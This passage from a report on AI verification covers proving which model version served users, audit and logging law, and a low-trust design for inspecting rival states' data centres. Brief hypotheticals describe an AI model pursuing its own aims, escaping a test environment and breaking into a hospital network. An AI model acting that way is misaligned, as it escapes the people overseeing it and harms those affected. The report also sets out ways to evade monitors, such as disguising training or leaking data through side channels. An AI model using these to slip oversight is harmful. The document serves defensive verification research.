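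Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit starting in January 2028, which neither of the other states does. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward (DLA Piper, 2026).

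None of this obliges the auditor to check which model users get. But the audit covers the company's own safety framework, so if Heron promised there to serve only registered versions and keep a tamper-evident log, the auditor would have to examine that promise. Breaking it could lead to a civil penalty, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Companies have a reason not to make such a promise, because a vaguer framework is easier to follow.

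A federal law might change the auditors' role. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. The licence could require auditors to confirm the model version.

### China's filing system

China already has an official list of models. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers a service that could influence public opinion. Since 2024, apps have had to display the name and filing number of the model they use. During inspections, providers must explain their training data and algorithms and give the authorities technical support.

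China's cybersecurity law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Rules in force since September 2025 require most AI-generated content to carry a label. A provider may give a user unlabelled content on request, but must keep a record of this for at least six months.

The filing number shows that the authorities accepted a service, but it doesn't identify the weights the service runs on. A national standard calls for a new safety assessment after an important update, so inspectors have to find out whether there has been one. A model commitment in each filing would let them compare the running model with the one they accepted, using the access they already have.

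### Technical standards and assurance levels

The AI Act leaves the technical details of logging to standards. A company that follows a European standard formally adopted by the EU for this purpose can presume it meets the matching legal requirement.

A draft of the logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European standards body CEN, defines traceability in terms close to the claim about the model version. An authority should be able to use the logs to verify that a system was "operating in conformity with the version placed on the market". If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft also says the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and its cause. CEN put the draft out for comment in May 2026 and has scheduled publication for May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin.

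The European draft builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, which circulated in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The international draft lists integrity checks, to ensure that nobody has tampered with the data, as a possible part of logging. But each organisation identifies its own integrity requirements, so a provider might decide that password protection is enough, even though its own administrators could still rewrite the log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) adds that under the draft, outsiders may receive logs only if they can store them securely and delete them when no longer needed. A foreign regulator would have to meet those conditions too. When Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) compared the two drafts in June, the international one had reached its final draft but neither was finished, so there was still time to ask for a model commitment and a published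 root.

Auditors also need a way to express how much confidence their conclusions deserve. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, proposed four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Level 1 resembles current practice, in which outsiders test a system with limited time and access. At level 2, auditors see more of a company's internal information, which AVERI considers a realistic near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 involve continuous checks, and level 4 evidence would have to withstand deliberate deception by the company, so that even states could rely on it.

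These levels measure confidence in an audit as a whole, so no single tool is enough to reach one. A test report that names a model commitment would improve a level 1 audit, because readers would know which model the auditor tested. Continuous checks would require something like a witnessed log with random samples. Level 4 is not achievable for now if the provider controls the building, because the provider could extract attestation keys or run a second, undeclared machine.

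### Dates, signatures and ledgers in court

If a provider challenges a regulator's decision in court, getting the evidence admitted is usually easy. EU courts weigh evidence mainly by how reliable it is. In US federal courts, a qualified person can certify in writing that a system produces accurate records or that a copy has the same hash as the original, usually without having to testify in person. Chinese courts can accept that data on a blockchain have not changed since they were stored, unless someone shows otherwise, but can still examine whether the data were true when they were stored.

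EU law gives some electronic evidence extra weight. Under the 2014 eIDAS regulation, companies that pass regular audits can offer "qualified" services. A court must presume that a qualified timestamp shows the right date and that the data it covers have not changed since, unless someone provides evidence to the contrary. Other timestamps are also admissible, but the party relying on them may have to prove they are accurate.

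A 2024 amendment extended this treatment to electronic ledgers. Courts must presume that the records in a qualified ledger are unaltered and in the right order. Only qualified providers can run such a ledger, so neither Heron's own log nor a public blockchain such as Ethereum would count.

Heron could get most of the benefit more simply by buying a qualified timestamp for the root of its log each day. The presumption would cover the root, and an expert could then show that a particular answer was among that day's records. Timestamp services outside the EU are qualified only if the EU has recognised them, so an American developer should use a European one.

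Companies must use a qualified electronic signature on the documents they send to the European Commission in these proceedings. If the Commission can't verify a signature, it treats the document as not received. A developer can sign the model files with an ordinary key, but the accompanying letter needs a qualified signature.

The evidence may also have to last much longer than the legal minimum for keeping logs. The Commission has five years to fine a provider of a general-purpose model, and interruptions can extend this to ten, or longer if a court case is pending. A provider that deletes everything after six months may have no evidence left to defend itself. Roots and timestamps take up almost no space, so Heron could keep them for ten years even if privacy law requires it to delete the conversations sooner. It would need to renew the timestamps before the cryptography behind them becomes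 outdated.

### Foreign auditors and foreign data

A regulator does not have to accept the judgement of another country's auditor. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. An auditor paid by Heron for its Illinois audit would therefore be at a disadvantage, even if Illinois considers the auditor independent. The AI Act lets testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU certify high-risk systems, but this provision does not cover evaluations of general-purpose models.

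Cryptographic evidence is easier to use in another jurisdiction than an auditor's opinion because a second expert can check it. If the Illinois audit includes signed roots and proofs for sampled answers, the Commission's expert can verify them without trusting the first auditor. Staff interviews and judgements about internal controls still depend on that auditor.

Data laws can prevent the second check. Conversation logs almost always contain personal data, and the EU restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. An order from a foreign authority does not by itself justify a transfer unless an international agreement supports it. China forbids organisations to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

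Roots and attestations contain none of the conversations, so a provider can usually send them abroad. It is less clear whether it can send hashes of individual answers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that data without names is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. A regulator that receives only hashes made with secret random numbers may be such a recipient. If it also wants to recompute answers, it needs the text, and sending an expert to where the text is held may be simpler than sending the text abroad.

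### A worked case: from March to June

Suppose Heron is an American company with a closed model and many users in Europe. It registers and releases the model on 1 March 2027, and an outside evaluator tests it later that month. In this version of the example, Heron changes nothing afterwards. In July, the AI Office asks Heron to show that the model people used in June was the one the evaluator tested. Heron answered 30 million requests in June, 1.5 million of them from the EU.

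Heron should have most of the evidence ready before the AI Office asks:

| Document | Date | What it proves | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry with the model commitment and a qualified timestamp | 1 March | Heron had fixed this version by that date | Whether Heron served it |
| Test report that names the commitment, with a certificate linking the two | 31 March | The results belong to this version | Faults that the tests missed |
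| All registry entries since March | 30 June | Heron declared no other version | Undeclared versions |
| Daily log roots with witness signatures and qualified timestamps | 1 to 30 June | Nobody has changed the records since | Records that were false or missing from the start |
| Randomly chosen records, recomputed by an expert | July | Nearly all logged answers came from this version | Rare substitutions |
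| Receipts and answers from users in Europe | June and July | The log matches what these users received | Answers that nobody compared |
| Statement with a qualified signature | July | Who is legally responsible for the claim | The statement could be false |

The test report must cover the full configuration, and the timing of the evaluation also matters. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A provider might cite this exemption to withhold records of those tests. Heron released its model before the evaluation, so it can't use that argument.

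If Heron had secretly switched to a 4-bit copy in May, the registry, the test report and the daily roots would look the same. The recomputed sample would reveal the switch, and one long answer might be enough to detect it.

The AI Office appoints an expert, who works on Heron's premises because the weights are secret. The expert first hashes the weights and configuration together with the secret random number and confirms that the result matches the March commitment. Without this step, Heron could provide the 4-bit copy for the recomputation and every answer would match. The AI Office then picks the records with fresh randomness.

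The AI Office should draw its sample from European records only. Suppose Heron used a cheaper model for 1% of its European answers and nowhere else. These 15,000 answers would be 0.05% of the worldwide log. For a 99% chance of finding one, the expert would have to check 9,209 answers from the whole log but only 459 from the European part. The log must therefore record each user's region, and the AI Office has to make sure that Heron hasn't labelled some European requests as American.

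If the expert checks 4,603 European answers and all of them pass, the AI Office can be 99% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the logged European answers came from another version. Up to 1,500 answers in June could still have come from another version. That may be acceptable if the worry is that Heron wants to save money, but not if Heron might have targeted a few hundred journalists.

The log could also be incomplete. For systems built on a company's own model, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including the power to buy products under a false identity. It could have opened ordinary accounts in several EU countries in June, asked everyday questions and saved the answers with their receipts. It could also have received each daily root from Heron as it appeared and signed it as a witness. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to set up such live connections.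 Both measures have to start before June, so a regulator that expects to need this evidence can't wait until it suspects something.

If the AI Office remains unconvinced and issues preliminary findings, Heron has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. Annexes that serve purely as evidence don't count towards the page limit, so Heron can attach its proofs as annexes.

### Cost, false assurance and small firms

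Providers may object to the cost. At Solberg's prices, proving a few thousand answers from an open model costs only a few hundred dollars. The main expense is paying experts to read the configuration, visit the data centre and investigate any failures. A large provider might face such requests from several countries at once, but regulators can share much of the evidence, since they can all rely on the same registry and daily roots while drawing their own samples. Giving each regulator separate access to the weights instead would cost more and increase the risk of theft. The AI Office can also recover its supervision costs from companies that break the rules, so an honest provider would pay only for its own part.

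The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. Officials may take a valid proof as a sign that the system is safe or lawful because it looks authoritative. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions don't satisfy the Act when people and AI work together. Knowing which model ran doesn't explain the many serious failures that happen because nobody knew who was responsible, or because the person who should have checked the output didn't.

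An investigator who doesn't know which version ran can't rule out a changed model as the cause of a failure, so the record needs to include the version. Regulators can reduce the risk of overconfidence by having the certificate state its limits. For example, Heron's certificate could state that a sample of European answers from June matched the version in the March test report, and that the check did not cover the model's safety or how customers used it.

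Small firms may have trouble with even basic records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of log retention among the things small companies are likely to lack. A clinic or recruitment agency can't be expected to run witnesses or commission zero-knowledge proofs. The American laws mostly avoid the problem through their revenue threshold. The EU lets small firms simplify their quality management and caps their fines lower, but a small provider of a high-risk system must still keep logs.

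Most of these firms build on a large company's model, and that company can produce the evidence more easily. Under the amended AI Act, suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply. A small firm could use this agreement to ask for the model commitment, notice of every new version and a receipt for each answer. It would then only have to store the receipts with its own logs. But small firms have little bargaining power, so regulators may need to publish a standard clause that large suppliers are expected to accept.

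## Checking AI use in a rival state's data centre

A regulator can fine a company that turns away the regulator's expert, but a state has no such power over a rival with which it has made an agreement. The state must expect the rival's government, companies and guards to work together to hide a violation, and the rival must expect the inspectors to try to steal its model weights. Neither state will rely on attestation keys that the other's chip makers could misuse.

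*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes a design for this situation. It was published as a draft to attract criticism, and nobody has built the whole system. In its example, the United States, China and other countries agree to register their AI models, run only approved ones, and ban uses such as secret influence campaigns. The hardest violation to detect would be secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose, because a check of which model ran would find nothing wrong.

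### The covert adversary

A covert adversary is one who cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. Cankaya takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, and argues that it fits states that want to keep an agreement alive while breaking it. Cheating doesn't pay such a state if

```
chance of being caught × cost of being caught  >  gain from cheating
```

Suppose a state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating. A detection rate just above 10% would then be enough to deter it. If 0.1% of a data centre's answers break the rules, a verifier needs 106 random checks to reach that rate, by the sampling formula. A verifier that makes 100 checks a day has a 95% chance of catching the cheating within a month.

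A covert adversary has to stay hidden every time, whereas an attacker on a computer system can usually keep trying until it succeeds once, which puts defenders at a disadvantage. The covert adversary can improve its odds by building a copy of the inspection equipment, practising in secret, and using only the attacks that work reliably.

Sampling is less effective against rare violations. Cankaya considers a group of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, and estimates that 100 more GPUs could prove about 11,000 of those answers a day with zkLLM, a 2024 proof system, if the model had 13 billion weights. If one request in a million were banned, there would be 17,000 violations a day. The 11,000 checks would have about a 1% chance of finding one on any given day and a 98% chance over a year. A state that needed a forbidden answer only once would almost certainly escape detection.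 Cankaya leaves open how much secret use would matter.

### One answer under the MIRI design

Suppose the United States and China have such an agreement, and someone asks Heron's model a question. Heron and the American government are the prover, and China is the verifier. In a Chinese data centre the roles would be reversed.

Heron's GPUs work in groups of a few hundred. Each group can communicate with the outside only over links where a network tap copies the traffic.

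1. The question and the answer cross the tapped link, mixed with other users' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches. It runs no software that anyone could reprogram, and it can't tell which batch belongs to which question.
2. The hashes leave for China over an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives Heron the same signal. Heron hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent only the correct hashes.
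3. Heron keeps the plaintext, the readable data behind the hashes. It also writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each answer.
4. Later, China chooses some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into an isolated room in Heron's data centre.
5. Heron supplies the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
6. Three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the plaintext against the hashes and run the model again. They also check that the model is on the approved list and that the use is allowed.
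7. If all three agree, the room releases a short result in a form that both sides have approved. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the list of hashes checked.

Heron fails outright if it can't produce plaintext that matches the hashes. If the model gives a different answer the second time, Heron may have lied about what it ran, or the equipment may be faulty. If the three clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and both sides investigate.

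The tap closes a gap in the logs that providers keep themselves. It hashes every answer that crosses the link, so Heron can't leave one out or later invent a harmless conversation that matches the hashes.

The second run must match the first exactly, because Heron could hide messages in any differences the verifier tolerated. To reproduce the rounding, Heron records the type of processor, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among processors, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the model is running. With this information, the clusters can add the numbers in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has done this for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but the software is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed.

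Storage could also be a burden. Services that send answers one token at a time add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). At 300 tokens an answer, 17 billion answers would produce about a petabyte a day, nearly all of it packaging. Heron would have to store this data or be able to recreate it exactly.

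### Working with chips that the other side distrusts

Close inspection can't prove that a complex chip has no hidden weakness. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any parts, and that even an electron microscope would probably not reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

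Cankaya therefore has each side rely on its own chips and monitor what the other side's chips send. The only parts both sides must inspect contain no computing logic. A basic splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The one-way link, called a data diode, has only a laser at one end and only a detector at the other. Heron can add splitters to look for any light travelling the wrong way.

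China might still use its tap to leak Heron's secrets through the timing or colour of the tap's light. Heron's equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and sends it on as new light, at times that Heron chooses. China may then suspect this equipment of changing the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the tap for comparison.

Heron could also use the traffic to smuggle out the results of secret work. Every internet packet contains some numbers that the sender chooses freely, and these could carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that replaces them with random numbers and evens out the timing of the packets. If one side chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them jointly by a coin-flip protocol. In a typical version, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and they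 combine the two. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

Rerunning large models in the isolated room requires fast GPUs, which neither side can fully secure. Each side therefore controls its GPUs from a small, simple computer, which gives them the inputs but not the result that Heron claimed. A sabotaged GPU can't copy a result it hasn't received, so it has to do the computation. The small computer then compares the GPUs' result with Heron's.

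A cluster could still leak one bit at a time by deliberately giving a different result from the others, since outsiders would see that the room had released nothing. The two sides would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate. The room as a whole has a precedent in arms control, where a system called CIVET analyses radiation from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

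### Guards, leaks and cost

All of this depends on physical security, because Heron could otherwise run a cable around the tap. Guards, cameras and sensors would continuously watch the outside of the building, the cables, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Other sensors would pick up suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen splitters and other parts, and could take them to a laboratory. Cankaya does not expect tamper-evident seals to replace guards in the foreseeable future. The paper also leaves open how to install and power the taps securely.

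Servers can also leak data through radio waves and power lines. The design uses jamming and filters to keep these leaks below the kilobit-per-second range, because stopping them completely would be much harder. At one kilobit per second, transmitting 100 billion weights in 4-bit format would take almost 13 years. But the same leak could carry nearly two million words of text a day, so the limit is much better at keeping a large model from escaping than at keeping it from being used secretly.

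Even a leak of a few bits could matter in the isolated room, because Chinese equipment there handles Heron's weights and its customers' data. The room might contain only three racks of servers, so it is more practical to guard closely than a whole data centre.

The design's cost target is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The taps should fit within this. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the external links would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the data centre, and tapping the internal links about 0.2% to 1.5%. Guards, shielding and isolated rooms would cost extra. Internal links are more expensive to tap because GPUs exchange far more data with each other than with users. Checking training would require either internal taps or a perimeter around the whole cluster, so the design is closer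 to practical use for inference.

### Six layers of verification

The MIRI design relies mainly on one kind of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six kinds, called layers. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | Rests on | Readiness and main weakness |
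|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips | Some versions are common, but suppliers may be untrustworthy and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices | Can be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters, with recomputation | Separate devices | Can be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain and the analysis needs trusted computers |
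| Whistleblower programmes | People | Ready to use, but depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | People | Fairly simple, with precedents, but staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | People | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The MIRI design combines the second layer's taps with the third layer's recomputation. Baker and colleagues drew on interviews with 18 experts and found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified. But they expected that states could get around the chip and device layers until research progressed substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation.

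Whistleblowers are also the best defence against some attacks on the devices. Bypassing a network tap would require help from technicians, guards and managers, any of whom might report it. But a whistleblower is unlikely to know which weights answered a particular question, so technical evidence is still needed even when human sources reveal that something is wrong.

### Tests of taps, power sensors and memory wipes

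Most of the parts for network taps already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, and researchers at Rice University built a gateway that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Each of these systems has a single owner who trusts it, but a version for two rivals exists only as a design. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether splitters work at the very high speeds of GPU links.

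A GPU draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers questions (inference), and a verifier can measure this with its own sensor around the power cable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used 930 five-second samples from an NVIDIA H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Its classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

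The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on examples of the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training. The fourth involved training only a small adapter and mixing that work with ordinary inference. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for a brief drop in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98%.

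*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the GPU's supply current during permitted work and later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. In a test on one H200, training replaced inference 188 times, for between five seconds and four minutes each time. The monitor detected every switch, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

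The monitor's weak point is the first recording, which sets its alarm threshold. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used for this, the monitor missed all the training in the hardest test, in which training and inference shared the GPU. It still gave no false alarms and caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training that is hard to detect.

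Both studies used a single GPU, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, whereas a large service runs many models on thousands of GPUs. An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, and neither method is designed to identify the model. Power readings could therefore reveal secret training, but probably not a switch from one version of Heron's model to another.

A verifier can use a memory test to remove a secret model by making the prover overwrite all the memory where it could be stored. The verifier sends a random starting value, from which the prover computes enough numbers to fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random positions and allows too little time for the prover to recompute them or fetch them from another machine. The prover can answer reliably only if it has stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

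Amodo Design tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and overwrote an attached drive and more than 1.9 of the computer's 2 gigabytes of memory. From tests on H200 hardware, samdorey estimates in *Memory Wipes* that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 over the whole wipe.

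Some memory must hold the software that runs the wipe. Amodo aims to keep this memory below one gigabyte, but one gigabyte could still hold a model with about two billion 4-bit weights. The wipe must also cover all connected machines at once, or the prover could move the secret model between them. Heron would have to stop serving users during the wipe, so long wipes would be expensive.

RAND researchers are working on related methods. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Friedman discussed how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely for later recomputation, and Baker proposed memory tests as a basis for proving what a data centre is doing. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that such tests could make it unnecessary to replace or modify the data centre's hardware.

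### Objections to the design

Critics of the MIRI draft argue that exact recomputation is too demanding, because every program involved has to give reproducible results and any update could break this. They also argue that if monitored computers became slow or awkward to use, developers would move even legal work elsewhere. The reply is that inference software often gives identical results under fixed conditions already, and that developers want reproducibility anyway because it makes training more stable. This is a good answer for inference, but training is harder to check. Each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so a verifier needs a record of the model's state at that point to recheck a step without much computation.

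False alarms are a more serious difficulty, because the covert adversary is deterred only if a failed check is good evidence of cheating. A computer can settle whether a model is on the approved list, but deciding whether an answer helped with a banned influence campaign takes judgement, which the design leaves to AI agents in the isolated room. These agents will make mistakes, and a state could cheat rarely enough that its violations look like false alarms. Cankaya acknowledges this problem and calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms before anyone relies on the system. The design is therefore more convincing as a check on which model ran than on what people used it for.

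Some critics would start with something simpler, such as using the measurements that cloud companies already collect to distinguish training from inference. A suspicious reading would lead to an inspection. This would be quicker to introduce, but the measurements come from the prover's own software, which could falsify them. Cankaya also argues that rough totals are little help in checking whether a state is following rules on particular models and uses.

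Training that spans several data centres is also awkward to check, because enormous amounts of data would pass between the sites. The verifier could tap a random selection of the fibres and change the selection without warning. It would also have to secure the long cables between the sites.

Another objection is that the adversary might be the AI model itself. A model that pursued its own aims through permitted traffic would leave consistent records, and the threat of a broken agreement might not deter it. The MIRI design covers only cheating by states, so it would need separate safety checks on the model.

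### Data centres nobody declared

Taps, sensors and memory wipes work only in buildings the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate goal, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude it from their design. Critics point out that the arrangement therefore depends on reliable records of where AI chips have gone.

The verification layers that rely on people are the main means of finding a hidden site. A construction worker or engineer might report it, or an intelligence agency might notice unusual purchases. Satellite images and public records can also help. A large site is hard to hide, and Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, a scale that fits the training of a leading model.

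Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. One server with eight B200 GPUs has enough memory for many large models, and a few such servers would fit in an ordinary office building. That would be enough for an intelligence agency, though not for millions of users. Taps and guards would make it harder to smuggle newly trained weights to such a building, but a state that copied its models there before the taps went in would still have them.

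## Which agreements between states the evidence could support

How much of this equipment two states need depends on what they have agreed. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, sort possible agreements into five families and estimate which of them states could check:

| Family | Example | Checkable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
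|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | Work together toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect dangerous computations and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Set rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
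| Regulate | Set rules for AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These estimates are cautious because Harack and colleagues assume that states will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms may quickly make the same hardware more capable, and that treaties might have to cover even the AI that armies and intelligence agencies use in secret.

The last three examples are harder because they concern computations, which a rival can't observe from outside; a satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are calculating. Harack and colleagues think that within a few years states could check whether data centres follow agreed rules, using simple purpose-built hardware in each one and a jointly verified data centre for confidential computations. The MIRI design similarly uses taps and an isolated room.

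Proof of which model ran is also useful in the easier families of agreements. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China share their approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. If one side also shared its results, it could use a certificate like CACTEE's to show that they came from a real model without handing the model over. If one state gave another access to its best model, the recipient could ask for proof that it was getting the promised version. This case is unusually simple because the recipient already has the questions and answers it wants to check.

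### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

States that want an agreement soon can make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that most of the methods they review need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them.

The clearest example is finding out where a rival's AI chips are. In the technical version, each chip signs replies to servers around the world. If a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. However, anyone who extracts the chip's key can fake its location. In the simple version, which could start immediately, inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

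This requires a state to admit its rival's inspectors to some of its most sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are committed enough to accept this. Better technology would reduce the access a state has to grant, so the less two governments are willing to show each other, the more they depend on methods that don't exist yet.

### Deploying only evaluated models

An agreement to deploy only evaluated models makes the most direct use of proof of the model version, because checking compliance takes little judgement once the list of approved models exists. Each state registers its model commitments, and evaluators accepted by both sides test the models. The verifier then checks that sampled answers came from a model on the list. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights in a TEE during testing and deployment, but doubt that existing chips are secure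 enough against a powerful state. Rival states would therefore need something like the taps and recomputation in the MIRI design.

A state might not want to reveal which approved model a building uses. It could put commitments to the weights of all approved models in a Merkle tree and prove in zero knowledge that the weights it ran match one of them. The verifier would learn only that the model was on the approved list. No state has tried this, and the proofs would take so much computation that they could cover only a sample of answers.

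Even perfect evidence would not prove that the tests were good, and a model may hide an ability during testing. The evidence would also miss copies of a model outside the declared buildings, so Scher and Thiergart would use strong security to keep the weights inside data centres that the verifier watches closely.

Defining "deploy" could be as difficult as the cryptography. A developer might use a new model internally for months, to write software or design its successor, before releasing it to customers. A rule that covers only public services could therefore miss the most capable models. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, which draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification, Panda (2026) calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)".

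### Banning certain uses

Suppose two states agree not to use AI to plan attacks on each other's power grids. An approved model could help plan such an attack, so the verifier needs the text of each sampled request as well as proof of which model ran, and someone has to decide whether each request breaks the rule.

The two states could agree on a classifier, register it like any other model and prove that it ran on each sampled answer. This would show that neither side had weakened the classifier, but it would still make mistakes. In Cankaya's example of 11,000 checks a day and one banned request in a million, the verifier would find a violation about once every three months. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would raise 110 false alarms a day, or about 10,000 for every real violation.

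A state could also study the classifier and split a forbidden task into requests that look harmless. A ban on certain uses is therefore easiest to verify when the forbidden use needs many similar requests, as a large influence campaign might. It offers little protection against a single well-prepared request.

Weapons are the hardest case because a drone can carry its model and work without a network connection, and no army wants to show its logs to an enemy. If a treaty required a person to approve every strike, an army could log a signed approval for each one, publish only the root hash of each day's log, and reveal selected entries after a clash or once they were no longer secret. The log would show that someone had used an officer's key before a certain time, but not that the officer had read the machine's recommendation or had time to reject it.

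### Reporting incidents truthfully

Proof of which model version ran could make incident reports much more credible. Suppose an AI agent running on Heron's model breaks into a hospital network in China. The American government reports which version did it and when, and says that Heron has withdrawn that version.

China can test several parts of this report if Heron keeps a log whose checkpoints a Chinese witness signs. Heron opens the entries for the agent's actions, and their inclusion proofs show that they were in the log before anyone noticed the break-in. Experts recompute some of the agent's outputs to confirm which version produced them. The hospital has its own record of what reached its network, and Heron could not have edited it. If that record matches the log, China has good reason to believe that part of the report. Later samples can show whether the withdrawn version is still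 answering logged requests.

A denial is harder to check. If the attacking agent used an open model, recomputation might identify the weights, but anyone could have run them.

If an incident harms nobody abroad, such as a model escaping from a test environment and being caught an hour later, people outside the country may not know it happened. If the state stays silent, there is no report to check against other evidence. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations scientific advisory board, warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside oversight. It lists whistleblower protection alongside audit trails and hardware attestation, and a whistleblower may be the only source for incidents like this.

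### Dividing computing between training and inference

Two states might agree that each will use at most 20% of its declared AI chips for training. Each data centre would log what each chip did every hour. The verifier would rerun a sample of the declared work and use power sensors to look for unlogged training. If 3% of the chip-hours remained unexplained, the true share of training could be as high as 23%, which the other side might tolerate.

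A limit on the size of each training run needs a far more complete account. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work for MIRI, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. Take Gloria Z's example of 10,000 GPUs again, with the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty:

```
Operations in a year:   10,000 GPUs × 10^15 a second × 31.5 million seconds = 3.2 × 10^26
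Share that is enough for a forbidden run:   10^24 / (3.2 × 10^26) = 0.3%
```

The verifier would have to account for 99.7% of the year's computing to rule out a violation, and more in a larger data centre.

Scher and Thiergart would rather make secret training impractical. In their example, each group of 128 chips has fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. If the slow link carried 4 megabytes a second, enough for hundreds of thousands of words, groups training a 100-billion-weight model together would need 14 hours for each exchange of about 200 gigabytes of updates. A cheat could reduce the total delay by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. One group could also reach 10²⁴ operations by itself in about three months, at the chip speed assumed above. The method is therefore better suited to stopping very large runs than to enforcing the strict threshold.

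The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then trains on the ones that score well. Generating them looks exactly like serving users. Recomputation would confirm that the declared model produced every answer, but would not reveal that the developer had saved them to train the next model. States that agree on a split between training and inference would have to decide which side this work counts toward.

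### Instruments that rivals have trusted before

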